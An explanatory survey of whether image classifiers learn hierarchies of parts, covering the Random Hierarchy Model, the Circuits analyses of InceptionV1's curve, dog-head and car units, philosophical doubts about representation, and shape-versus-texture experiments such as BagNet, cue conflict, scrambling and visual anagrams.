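Suppose the rules contain two low-level features, A and B, and the layer has ten outputs, one per class. Every version of A might produce 14% for the first class, 8% for the second and so on, while every version of B produces 9% and 12%. Each output responds to every feature to a different degree, so none is a detector for A or B, and someone who examined the units one by one would call them all polysemantic. The features appear only in the combined pattern of the ten outputs. To find them, one would have to run the layer on many groups and sort the resulting lists of outputs into clusters.

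These stand-ins also capture only how a part relates to the labels. If headlights and number plates predicted the same kinds of vehicle equally well, a layer of this type would give them the same list, even though they look nothing alike.

Networks trained in the usual way may represent features differently. But in the one-step analysis of Cagnetta and colleagues, each unit's weights are a random mixture of the class counts, so individual units do not correspond to individual features either. If this also holds for larger networks, a network could learn a hierarchy of parts almost perfectly without any unit corresponding to a single part.

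### What deep networks can represent cheaply

An older line of work asks how large a network has to be to represent a hierarchical function at all, leaving aside whether training would find it. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, consider functions built up in pairs. With eight inputs, four small functions each combine two neighbouring inputs, two more combine the four results in pairs, and a last one combines the remaining two. This is the same tree as in the example with eight symbols, but with continuous numbers as inputs. Suppose the function has *n* inputs, does not change too steeply, and must be correct to within an error *ε*. Apart from constant factors, a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs

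$$\varepsilon^{-n} \text{ units, and a deep network with the same tree needs } (n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2}$$

For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, the estimate is 100 million units for a shallow network and 700 for a deep one. The deep network has to approximate seven small functions with two inputs each, so the exponent is 2 regardless of the total number of inputs. The network's connections don't have to match the tree exactly, as long as they include it.

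The figure for the shallow network applies to the hardest functions of *n* inputs. Hierarchical functions are a special case that could be easier, but Poggio and colleagues also give examples with a provably large gap. They attribute the advantage to the small number of inputs at each step rather than to sharing weights across positions. In their test on CIFAR-10 photographs, five-layer networks with local templates did much better than fully connected ones, whether or not they shared weights.

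A network may fail to learn a function even if it can represent it compactly. A deep network can represent parity as compactly as any other function with the same tree, but ordinary training fails on it. A suitable architecture was not enough for the lazy networks either. Neither the number of units nor the number of examples determines whether a single unit comes to represent a given part.

### How photographs differ

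The Random Hierarchy Model puts every part in a fixed place, whereas the parts of a real object can shift. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added *s*<sub>0</sub> blank symbols for every informative one, so that each part can move within a small space. With one blank per part, the example has 64 places, eight of them filled. Convolutional networks then need (*s*<sub>0</sub> + 1)<sup>2</sup> times as many training examples as they would without blanks, or about four times as many here. Without weight sharing, the factor is (*s*<sub>0</sub> + 1)<sup>*L*</sup>, which is eight here and doubles with each further level.

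The networks needed the same amount of training data to learn to ignore these movements as to learn to ignore synonyms. Tomasini and Wyart suggest that this explains why, among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that react less to small distortions of the image also make fewer errors.

Parts in photographs are often ambiguous. A dark disc could be a wheel or the pupil of an eye, and only the surroundings settle which. The original model excludes this, but Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*, allowed a limited form of it in data modelled on sentences. In their version, a feature can have either two or three parts. A pair of symbols may be a complete feature, the beginning of a longer one, or two neighbours that belong to different features, and the network has to work out where each part begins and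 ends. Let *m*<sub>2</sub> and *m*<sub>3</sub> be the numbers of two-part and three-part versions. If both lengths are equally likely, the predicted number of examples is about

$$P^* \simeq 8^{L-1}\, v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}$$

Convolutional networks and transformers both followed the predicted scaling. When some sentences fitted more than one class, the convolutional networks came close to the best performance the ambiguity allowed. Parley and colleagues proved that an algorithm can recover the rules from such data, up to the names of the features, but for neural networks the scaling law is a conjecture supported by experiments. They also do not explain how a convolutional network tracks which features are adjacent when their lengths vary.

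None of these models includes occlusion. A car behind a lamp post may have only one visible wheel, but the artificial inputs always contain every part of the version chosen. Clutter may even be a reason to have a hierarchy. Poggio, Anselmi and Rosasco (2015), in *I-theory on depth vs width*, argue that shallow networks cannot recognise an object regardless of its position when other objects surround it. This claim again concerns what networks can compute rather than what they learn.

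Photographs also do not form a strict tree. The model picks the version of each part independently, but in a photograph the two visible wheels of a car usually match, and the same light falls on the whole scene. A contour can belong to two objects, which a strict tree does not allow because each part belongs to exactly one whole. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* lists dependence on context and departures from a tree among the problems for future work.

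Cagnetta and colleagues applied their law to CIFAR-10. Assuming ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 versions of each feature, it predicts that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support, since the numbers of levels and versions are guesses. With four levels instead of three, the predicted range would be 6,250 to about 500,000.

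Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide better evidence that the Random Hierarchy Model captures something about photographs. Researchers can add noise to a photograph and let a diffusion model remove it. For data from the Random Hierarchy Model, theory predicts that the class changes abruptly at a certain amount of noise, while many low-level features survive and become parts of the new object. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* found this pattern in experiments on photographs, and simpler statistical models of images do not predict it. The result suggests that different kinds of object share low-level parts and that a generative model can reuse them. An image classifier has an easier task, and could use fewer of these parts or rely less on how they fit together.

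## Curves, dog heads and cars in InceptionV1

Photographs have no known rules like those that define the Random Hierarchy Model, so anyone looking for a part hierarchy in a network trained on them has to work out what its units respond to and then read the weights between them. The most detailed attempt is the Circuits project, a series of articles that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published in 2020 and 2021. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. Researchers were still re-examining its curve detectors in 2026.

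### Naming the units

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues compare reading a network's weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense.

Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for a 2020 conference talk, describes a unit in a middle layer that responds strongly to photographs of dogs' heads. The photographs alone don't show that it detects whole heads, since a unit that responded only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads, would respond to many of the same pictures. The researchers therefore generated an image for the unit, adjusting the pixels step by step to raise its response. The result had a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as on a head, which makes "dog head" a better name than "snout". Everything in such an image is there because it increased the response,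 so the image is evidence of what causes the unit to respond, not only of what correlates with its response. But the image is extreme, and the unit could behave differently on ordinary photographs, so researchers still need to check the dataset examples that produce the strongest responses.

Curves allow stricter tests because they are easy to draw. Olah and colleagues drew curves with many orientations, radii and backgrounds. Each curve detector responded only near its own orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation responded instead.

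One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand and compared his labels with the responses of one curve detector. The patches that caused the strongest responses were reliably curves in the right orientation. Weak responses are far more common, and he found no curve in many of the patches that caused them, although some of these turned out to contain faint curves. The researchers estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the unit's total output. The name "curve detector" is therefore more accurate for the strong responses than for the weak ones.

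Some units detect things that nobody on the project had thought of, which is some evidence that the researchers weren't just finding what they expected. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that occurs where an object stands in front of a blurred background. In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

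### Curves made of smaller curves

One of InceptionV1's early layers has ten detectors for curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each for a different orientation. Most of their input comes from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each earlier curve detector to each later one. If both are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve of that orientation, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for a small piece of curve at each point along a larger one. If the earlier unit is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are larger on the side of the curve where the orientations line up better.

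The positive weights combine parts, because each piece of the curve has its own place. But they don't strictly require every part. Imperfect curves produce moderate responses, presumably because a good match along one stretch partly makes up for a bad one elsewhere. The negative weights, like those around the bars of the hand-built square detector, lower the response to something that doesn't belong, here a contour that bends the other way.

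Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that these grids of weights rotate along with the detectors. They call this equivariance. It leaves researchers with far fewer weights to read, because someone who understands one detector in the family more or less understands the others.

Their article also gives a good example of the same parts arranged differently. Units that detect short edges feed into one detector for small circles and another for lines spreading out from a centre. At each point around the centre, the circle detector has positive weights on edges perpendicular to the radius, while the line detector has positive weights on edges parallel to it. Larger circles are made of curves, with small curves forming a small circle in one layer and large curves forming a large circle two layers later. In this part of the network,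 a person can trace a hierarchy of parts from edges through lines and curves to circles.

Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though they describe their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. They also trained a new network in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was terrible because they had not tuned it, but it learned families of curve and boundary detectors much like those in InceptionV1. This makes it less likely that the rotated families are only a product of the researchers' interpretation.

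### Dog heads that face left or right

ImageNet has about a hundred categories of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for them. Some respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. Across three layers, these units form two mirrored sets that inhibit each other through negative weights. Later units have positive weights on both sets and respond to a head facing either way.

The earlier steps combine parts. For example, a unit for a head with a neck has positive weights on the head only on the side where the head should be. The last step combines variants, so either a left-facing or a right-facing head can activate the unit.

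Both kinds of step use positive weights, and position is less help in telling them apart than one might hope. The merged unit's positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in opposite directions, which allows the snout to end up at the same point either way. The variants therefore have somewhat different places, just as parts do. A better clue here is that the two sets of units inhibit each other in the layers before the merge. That would be an odd way to treat two parts of one object, which normally appear together. (It also means that the merged units behave a little like "one or the other, but not both".)

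A unit with neatly arranged inputs can also detect a common scene rather than the parts of one object. InceptionV1 has units for a person next to an animal, in two mirrored versions. Human detectors excite such a unit on the human side and inhibit it on the other, while dog detectors inhibit it on the human side. The weights look much like those for a head and a neck, even though the person and the dog are separate objects that often appear together.

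A single unit can also combine parts and variants at once. A horizontal line detector has positive weights on units that respond to one colour above another, and negative weights on units that respond to colours side by side. The different colour pairs are variants, because the detector responds to any of them, and the positions along the line are places for parts.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced separate left and right pathways. A cruder network could have added up eyes, snouts and fur with little regard for their position. The circuit they describe is real structure in the weights, but they acknowledge that eyes, snouts and fur also have more direct routes to the later head detectors, which bypass the left and right units.

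### Cars stored in dog detectors

The car unit, in a middle layer, is the closest of the three cases to the textbook picture. It has positive weights on window detectors at the top of its grid and on wheel detectors at the bottom. Voss and colleagues generated a separate image for each position in the grid to match all of the unit's weights there at once, and the images show windows above wheels. The method works here because each position has one main meaning. It would fail if a unit had positive weights on detectors for several unrelated things at the same position.

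These weights combine the obvious parts of a car. In the next layer, the car unit feeds a number of units that mostly detect dogs, so the car feature is spread over them rather than kept in a dedicated car unit.

This is superposition, and Olah and colleagues think its purpose is to represent more features with fewer units. A layer with *n* units can represent only *n* features if their directions must all be at right angles, but vastly more if the directions can overlap slightly. Overlap between cars and dogs does little harm as long as they rarely appear in the same place, because later layers can still distinguish them. The network has a unit that responds only to cars and mixes its signal with dogs in a later layer, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty separating the two.

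A made-up example shows how this can mislead someone reading the weights. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to beagles, another responds with 1 to poodles, and both respond with 1 to cars. A later unit with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1 works as a car detector, because it gives 1 for a car and 0 for a beagle or a poodle alone. It has the same weights and bias as the T detector, which required both a horizontal and a vertical bar. Someone who knew the two inputs only as "beagle" and "poodle" would conclude that the later unit detects a beagle together with a poodle. It does respond to that combination, but it is useful for detecting cars.

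So the part hierarchy of a car can be easy to read in one layer of the network and seriously misleading in the next.

### Removing a unit and rewriting the curves

A plausible explanation of some weights can still be wrong. One way to test it is to change the network and check whether the result matches its prediction. Olah and colleagues consider this a strength of studying small circuits, since claims about them are specific enough to be proven false.

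Olah reports in his slides that when the researchers removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This fits their account of the circuit. But removing almost any useful unit causes some errors, so the result is evidence for the specific role they assigned to this unit only if removing it caused fewer errors on animals that faced left.

The more ambitious test was to rebuild the curve detectors from scratch. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial version of the circuit, with weights chosen by people instead of by training. A small Python program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The program could be short because it repeated one recipe. It combined edge detectors into detectors for short lines, then combined those into detectors for longer lines and small curves,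 and then combined those into the final curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the new unit should detect, and rotating them gives detectors for the same shape in other orientations.

Cammarata and colleagues then measured how both versions responded to drawn curves. The handwritten detectors approximately matched the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but the trained detectors handle colour and texture much better. A curve in a photograph might be the rim of a cup against a patterned tablecloth, and the recipe above doesn't include the trained network's way of handling the pattern.

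This is still the best evidence in the project that someone had correctly read an algorithm from the weights. It shows that the recipe is enough to detect clean curves. It can't show by itself that the trained network uses the same recipe, since two different designs can compute the same function, as the square detectors made of corners and of sides did. But the researchers took this design from the trained weights, so a very different mechanism could be responsible only if the large, orderly weights they loosely copied mattered little and something else happened to produce the same responses.

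### What the circuit diagrams leave out

Most of the weights the project displays are expanded weights, and even the curve grids leave out one ReLU. Leaving out ReLUs usually seems to do little harm, but Voss and colleagues found that it clearly fails for the boundary detectors, which respond to the edges of objects.

A boundary detector takes input from two kinds of high-low frequency detectors, those with the fine detail on the left and those with it on the right. A unit two layers before the boundary detector that responds to fine detail on the left excites the first kind and inhibits the second. Both kinds excite the boundary detector, so the two routes cancel when their weights are multiplied out and added. The expanded weights therefore make it look as if fine detail has no effect on the boundary detector, when it can strongly excite or inhibit it, depending on which high-low frequency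 detectors are active. This is the same problem as with the unit that computed |*v* · *x*|, but InceptionV1 was not built to cause it.

Voss and colleagues suggest a few remedies, such as finding the largest effect one unit can have on the other, or calculating the effect for particular images and sorting the results into cases. The second approach needs images as well as weights.

A bigger worry is how much the diagrams omit. A unit has weights on hundreds of channels, and the researchers usually looked at the largest weights. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the long tail of smaller ones.

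Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used the car circuit as an example of this problem. They asked what justifies keeping the connections from windows, wheels and car bodies while ignoring all the others, and how much of the car unit's behaviour remains without those others. To measure this, they chose 60 units in each of several networks, including AlexNet and a version of Inception. They removed more and more of the connections leading to each unit, counting the whole grid of weights between two channels as one connection. They did not retrain the networks, and they measured how each unit's responses to 2,000 photographs changed.

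They ranked connections by the size of their weights or by scores that also used gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the unit on actual images. Ranking by the gradient scores preserved the unit's responses better in every network, though the largest weights are still a reasonable place to start looking for important connections.

The number of connections that can be removed without changing a unit's responses much varies widely between units. Hamblin and colleagues tested 896 units in a version of AlexNet that they had trained to have many weights near zero. After they removed half of the connections, every unit's responses still correlated above 0.99 with the originals. As they removed more, some units' responses stayed close to the originals while others quickly diverged. In one extreme case, 13 of 12,864 connections were enough to approximate the unit's responses. The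 unit's optimised image looked complicated, but the 13 connections mostly detected a magenta dot to the right of the centre, so naming units from optimised images alone can be misleading.

### Units with several meanings

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting some subtle feature that these things share and people overlook, because the images optimised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, not a mixture of them.

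Hamblin and colleagues asked the same question about a unit in AlexNet that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They removed connections to get one circuit for terriers and another for cylinders. With few connections left, each circuit kept the responses it was chosen for and lost the others. If one shared feature had caused both responses, the connections needed for terriers would also have been enough for cylinders. The two circuits shared most of their connections in the first layer but diverged in later layers. As a control, they divided the images into two random halves, each with both terriers and cylinders, and got two circuits that overlapped heavily and worked equally well on either half.

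They also applied the method to a circle detector, which gave perhaps the best support for part structure from outside the original project. They tested the unit on quarter circles of different sizes, turned to different angles. A reduced circuit for an arc at one angle still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than 10% of their connections. The unit therefore seems to use largely separate connections to detect different parts of a circle. It also has connections that inhibit its response to right-angled corners, which helps it distinguish circles from squares.

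These separations depend on choosing the right images. Someone has to notice that a unit responds to both terriers and metal before asking which connections contribute to each response.

Sparse dictionaries offer a more general way to separate the features that a unit combines. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied them to the same early layers. None of the ten curve detectors responds strongly to certain orientations, and Gorton's dictionary contained curve features for several of these. Another unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into two single curve features and one double one, and when Gorton increased the penalty for having many active features, the double one shrank and the single ones grew. Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic survey, but they suggest that the original list of curve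 detectors was incomplete because it included only individual units.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, go further and question whether there are separate curve detectors at all. Their dictionary groups directions into blocks, and a single block covered curves of every orientation. As they turned a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's response traced a closed loop. They split the loop into components that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which made up 59%, 18% and 12% of its variation. On this view, orientation is one continuous quantity, which the ten units sample at ten points and Gorton's extra features sample at more.

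If that is right, it is partly arbitrary where one curve feature ends and the next begins. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues more generally that the features in a sparse dictionary are not the only way to divide up a layer's activity, so they don't settle what the mechanism is. But the rule in the curve weights seems to hold however many features the orientations are divided into. Pieces of curve excite a larger curve when they line up with it and inhibit it when they oppose it, and this depends only on the difference between the two orientations.

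The examples also come from the tidier parts of the network. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues say they chose four evenly spaced curve detectors with clean weights to make the pattern easy to see. That is sensible in an explanation, but it makes the published grids atypical. The case studies show that InceptionV1 contains some readable part hierarchies, but they can't show what share of its computation works that way, since about 7,000 of its 10,000 units were not yet well understood in 2020.

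### Does a unit for wheels represent wheels?

A philosopher might object that this account assumes its most important point without argument, namely that the numbers in the network mean anything. The network only combines numbers, but calling one unit "wheel" and another "window" makes it sound as though it combines the concepts of a wheel and a window.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, develops this objection. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI, a representation is an internal state that has some identifiable effect on behaviour. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a model represents something in the world if the model corresponds to it. The correspondence can be detailed, as in a simple regression where nearly every variable stands for something measured,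 or loose, as in a grid simulation of fluids that gets the overall flow right although many of its components have no counterpart in a real fluid.

Duede accepts that networks represent things in the functional sense, and that a network as a whole is about something because its inputs and outputs are. He denies, though, that we have good reason to think its units and weights correspond in detail to aspects of the world. He thinks that when LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe each layer as building more abstract representations from those below, readers easily take them to mean that concepts are made of simpler concepts. But it is an assumption, not a finding, that the lower layers have such contents.

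He considers several arguments for the assumption. One is that convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex, which he compares to explaining why aeroplanes fly by pointing out that birds have wings too. Another relies on saliency maps. A map for a picture of an eagle may light up at the beak and eyes, but this doesn't show that the network recognises eagles by those features. Many other explanations fit the same map, and networks often rely on accidental cues such as a blurred background.

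Each layer is a function of the one before, but Duede says this does not help the argument either, because composing functions is not the same as composing meanings. At most, each layer represents the previous layer, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. The photograph may preserve information about the orchard. But tiny changes to an image can completely change a network's answer, so he doubts that information passes through the layers reliably enough to support the argument.

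The Circuits evidence is stronger than the kinds Duede criticises here. A saliency map shows which pixels mattered for one picture. The curve work shows that drawn curves activate the units, that the weights leading into them are arranged along a curve, that later units use their outputs to detect circles and spirals, and that a network built on this understanding behaves similarly. If "curve" were only a label the researchers had projected onto the units, it would be hard to explain why weights written to detect curves produced nearly the same responses.

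For curves, the causal tests largely answer the objection, but the detectors are fragile. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a detector's response by several standard deviations, so the correspondence between unit and curve is real but noisy, which is part of what Duede suspected.

The answer is weaker for dog heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal signal, from its content, which is what the signal stands for in the world. Removing the head-and-neck unit shows that the vehicle matters, and for which pictures, but it doesn't establish the content. The unit might stand for a dog's head turned to the right, or for a snout to the right of some fur, and in ordinary photographs these nearly always occur together. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model of a dog to generate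 heads from different angles. Extending this to heads with the parts moved around would separate the two readings.

The main evidence for the car is the weights and the generated images, which are good evidence that the unit in the middle layer combines windows and wheels in the right arrangement. Duede's doubts about individual units are largely justified one layer later, because no single unit there stands for a car. A combination of units may still do so, but someone has to find it and test it as thoroughly as the curve detectors. That would take a lot of work, since the researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months on it.

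## Whether image classifiers use the arrangement of parts

If a network recognises a car by finding windows above wheels, it should tend to misclassify a picture with the wheels above the windows. Researchers can test this by changing the images and checking whether the network's classifications change. They don't need to identify what any unit detects or examine the weights, so they can compare many classifiers. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the tests change different aspects of the images.

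Some early results suggested that networks use shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to small variations in shape and could explain many human judgements of shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called the usual account the "shape hypothesis". In this account, a network combines edges into wheels and windows, and then combines those into a car. They contrasted it with a "texture hypothesis", which holds that surface patterns such as fur matter more to these networks than the shape of the whole object.

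### A classifier that adds up small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that can't use the arrangement of large parts. They took a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and replaced many of its 3 by 3 templates with 1 by 1 templates, which cover a single position. Each unit in this network, called BagNet, depends on a patch of the image at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The network computes evidence for each class from each patch separately, then averages it over all the patches, so shuffling the patches would not change the average.

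With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

The most influential patches show how this is possible. The BagNets often identified a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a real bicycle does.

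So a classifier can do well on ImageNet without knowing how large parts fit together. To find out whether ordinary networks work in a similar way, Brendel and Bethge masked several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If *ℓ*(*x*) is the evidence for a class and *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the change that masks patch *i*, a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

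provided the patches are far enough apart. A network that requires several parts together does not. The T detector with a bias of −1, for example, drops from 1 to 0 if either bar disappears. The two separate losses add up to 2, but removing both bars costs only 1.

In VGG-16, another standard network, the two sides of the equation were closely correlated for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, which suggests that distant parts hardly interact. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. VGG-16 also recognised 90.1% of the original images and 79.4% after a program had turned them into jumbled textures, while people found the jumbled versions much harder to recognise. That program doesn't work with ResNets, so the result with jumbled images may not apply to them.

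### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues set shape against texture directly. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture:

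| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors and the car unit.

The architecture doesn't force this preference. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. BagNets did badly on the repainted images. The version with 9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for only 10.0% of them, compared with 70.0% of ordinary photographs.

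But a network could choose the cat's shape without using the arrangement of the cat's parts, since the outline of one pointed ear might be enough. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) tested this by asking networks and people to tell intact objects from versions with a disrupted overall structure. Networks trained on repainted images did no better than ordinary ones, and people did far better than both. This agrees with the earlier paper *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, which concluded that networks encode short pieces of contour and how neighbouring pieces relate, but not how all the pieces fit together.

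The conflict images also have problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence across the image. The texture also brings contours and colours with it. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

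Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, their first answer matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The standard score does not show this because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

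Kim and colleagues made a replacement dataset of 6,000 images, each with either a clear shape or a clear texture. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shapes come from classes such as clocks and the textures from different classes, such as strawberries, so the results don't show that texture is more important in general. The networks clearly can use shape when it is the only good cue. But "shape" here includes distinctive local details, so this test doesn't isolate arrangement either.

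### Scrambling pixels, then features

A more direct approach is to scramble the images. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) did this in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, scrambling the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in the same way for training and testing, as in the example of the shuffled clothing photographs. They compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, the older type in that example, on three tasks.

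On intact images, a deep convolutional network was clearly better at recognising objects than fully connected networks with as many parameters. Its advantage shrank with more thorough scrambling, and on completely scrambled images it did no better than they did. Convolutional networks were slightly better at classifying textures made from the photographs, and scrambling made almost no difference. A shallow fully connected network had the smallest errors in estimating an image's average colour, and scrambling, if anything, helped the convolutional network on this task.

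Deza and colleagues conclude that object recognition has the local, hierarchical structure that convolutional networks are suited to, and that the texture and colour tasks have less of it or none. The contrast between objects and colour is convincing, but the texture result is less clear because scrambling preserves every pixel's colour, and the networks may have relied on that.

Complete scrambling destroys edges, fur and wheels as well as their arrangement, so the object result shows that local order matters but doesn't show at what scale. Deza and colleagues also took networks trained on intact images and tested them on scrambled ones. The pattern of errors suggested that the convolutional networks relied on local correlations, while the fully connected ones relied more on coarse structure.

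In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) tested whether the arrangement of features matters. They first trained a network whose units depend only on small patches, much like a BagNet, and froze its weights. They then trained a second network on its outputs, with templates wide enough to combine features from different places. Finally, they shuffled the positions of the first network's features, which kept each feature intact and added no false edges to the image.

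How much the classifiers relied on the arrangement of parts depended on the images. Shuffling greatly reduced accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, which have no texture, but had a weak effect on a collection of animal photographs. ImageNet was in between because its classes differ widely. With 11-pixel patches, some classes kept 91% of their score after shuffling and others only 5%. Zebras and brain coral were among the least affected classes, and water towers and horse carts were among the most affected.

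Even for sketches, enlarging the first network's patches beyond 47 pixels, or about 4% of the image, helped little. Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks learn to arrange small features into medium-sized ones, but they found no sign of networks using the shape of a whole object. The two-stage networks are unusual, so they are better evidence of what a convolutional network can learn than of what a standard one learns.

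### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened, rather than which cue it follows when cues conflict. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disturb overall shape, and did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disturb local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

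The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
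| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more performance from the fine shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues therefore argue that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the conflict test made this look like a preference for texture. But by their own measures, the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture, so the two losses are not strictly comparable. The fine shuffle also adds false edges, and its tiles, about 37 pixels across, are small enough to cut through a face or a wheel. Part of the loss must therefore come from broken parts rather than misplaced ones.

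The coarse shuffle leaves more parts whole, and it hardly affected anyone. Recognising objects after a shuffle shows that an observer can manage without the arrangement of parts, but not that the observer ignores it when it is available. People can recognise a dog from its head alone, wherever the head is, but they would still notice that the head is in the wrong place.

The newer networks' high scores after the fine shuffle are ambiguous for the same reason. These networks might represent objects better, or just recognise fragments better. Training clearly matters, since changing it raised the score of the same ResNet-50 architecture from 27.6% to 61.8%. The images matter too, as ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended much more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas.

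### The same sixteen pieces, two animals

A test of whether a model uses the arrangement of parts should be impossible to pass by recognising fragments alone. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built such a test from pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They made the pairs with a diffusion model. At each noise-removal step, the program estimated how to make one arrangement look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, then combined the two estimates.

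A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on one in 81 pairs, or 1.2%. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both pictures.

| Network | Pairs with both pictures right |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
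| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% |

These are five of the 86 models they tested, and the best came close to human scores. DINOv2 is a transformer trained on unlabelled images, and SigLIP is one trained to match images with text. The pieces form new patterns where they meet, and a network might have recognised the animals from those seams alone. The BagNet's low score is evidence against this.

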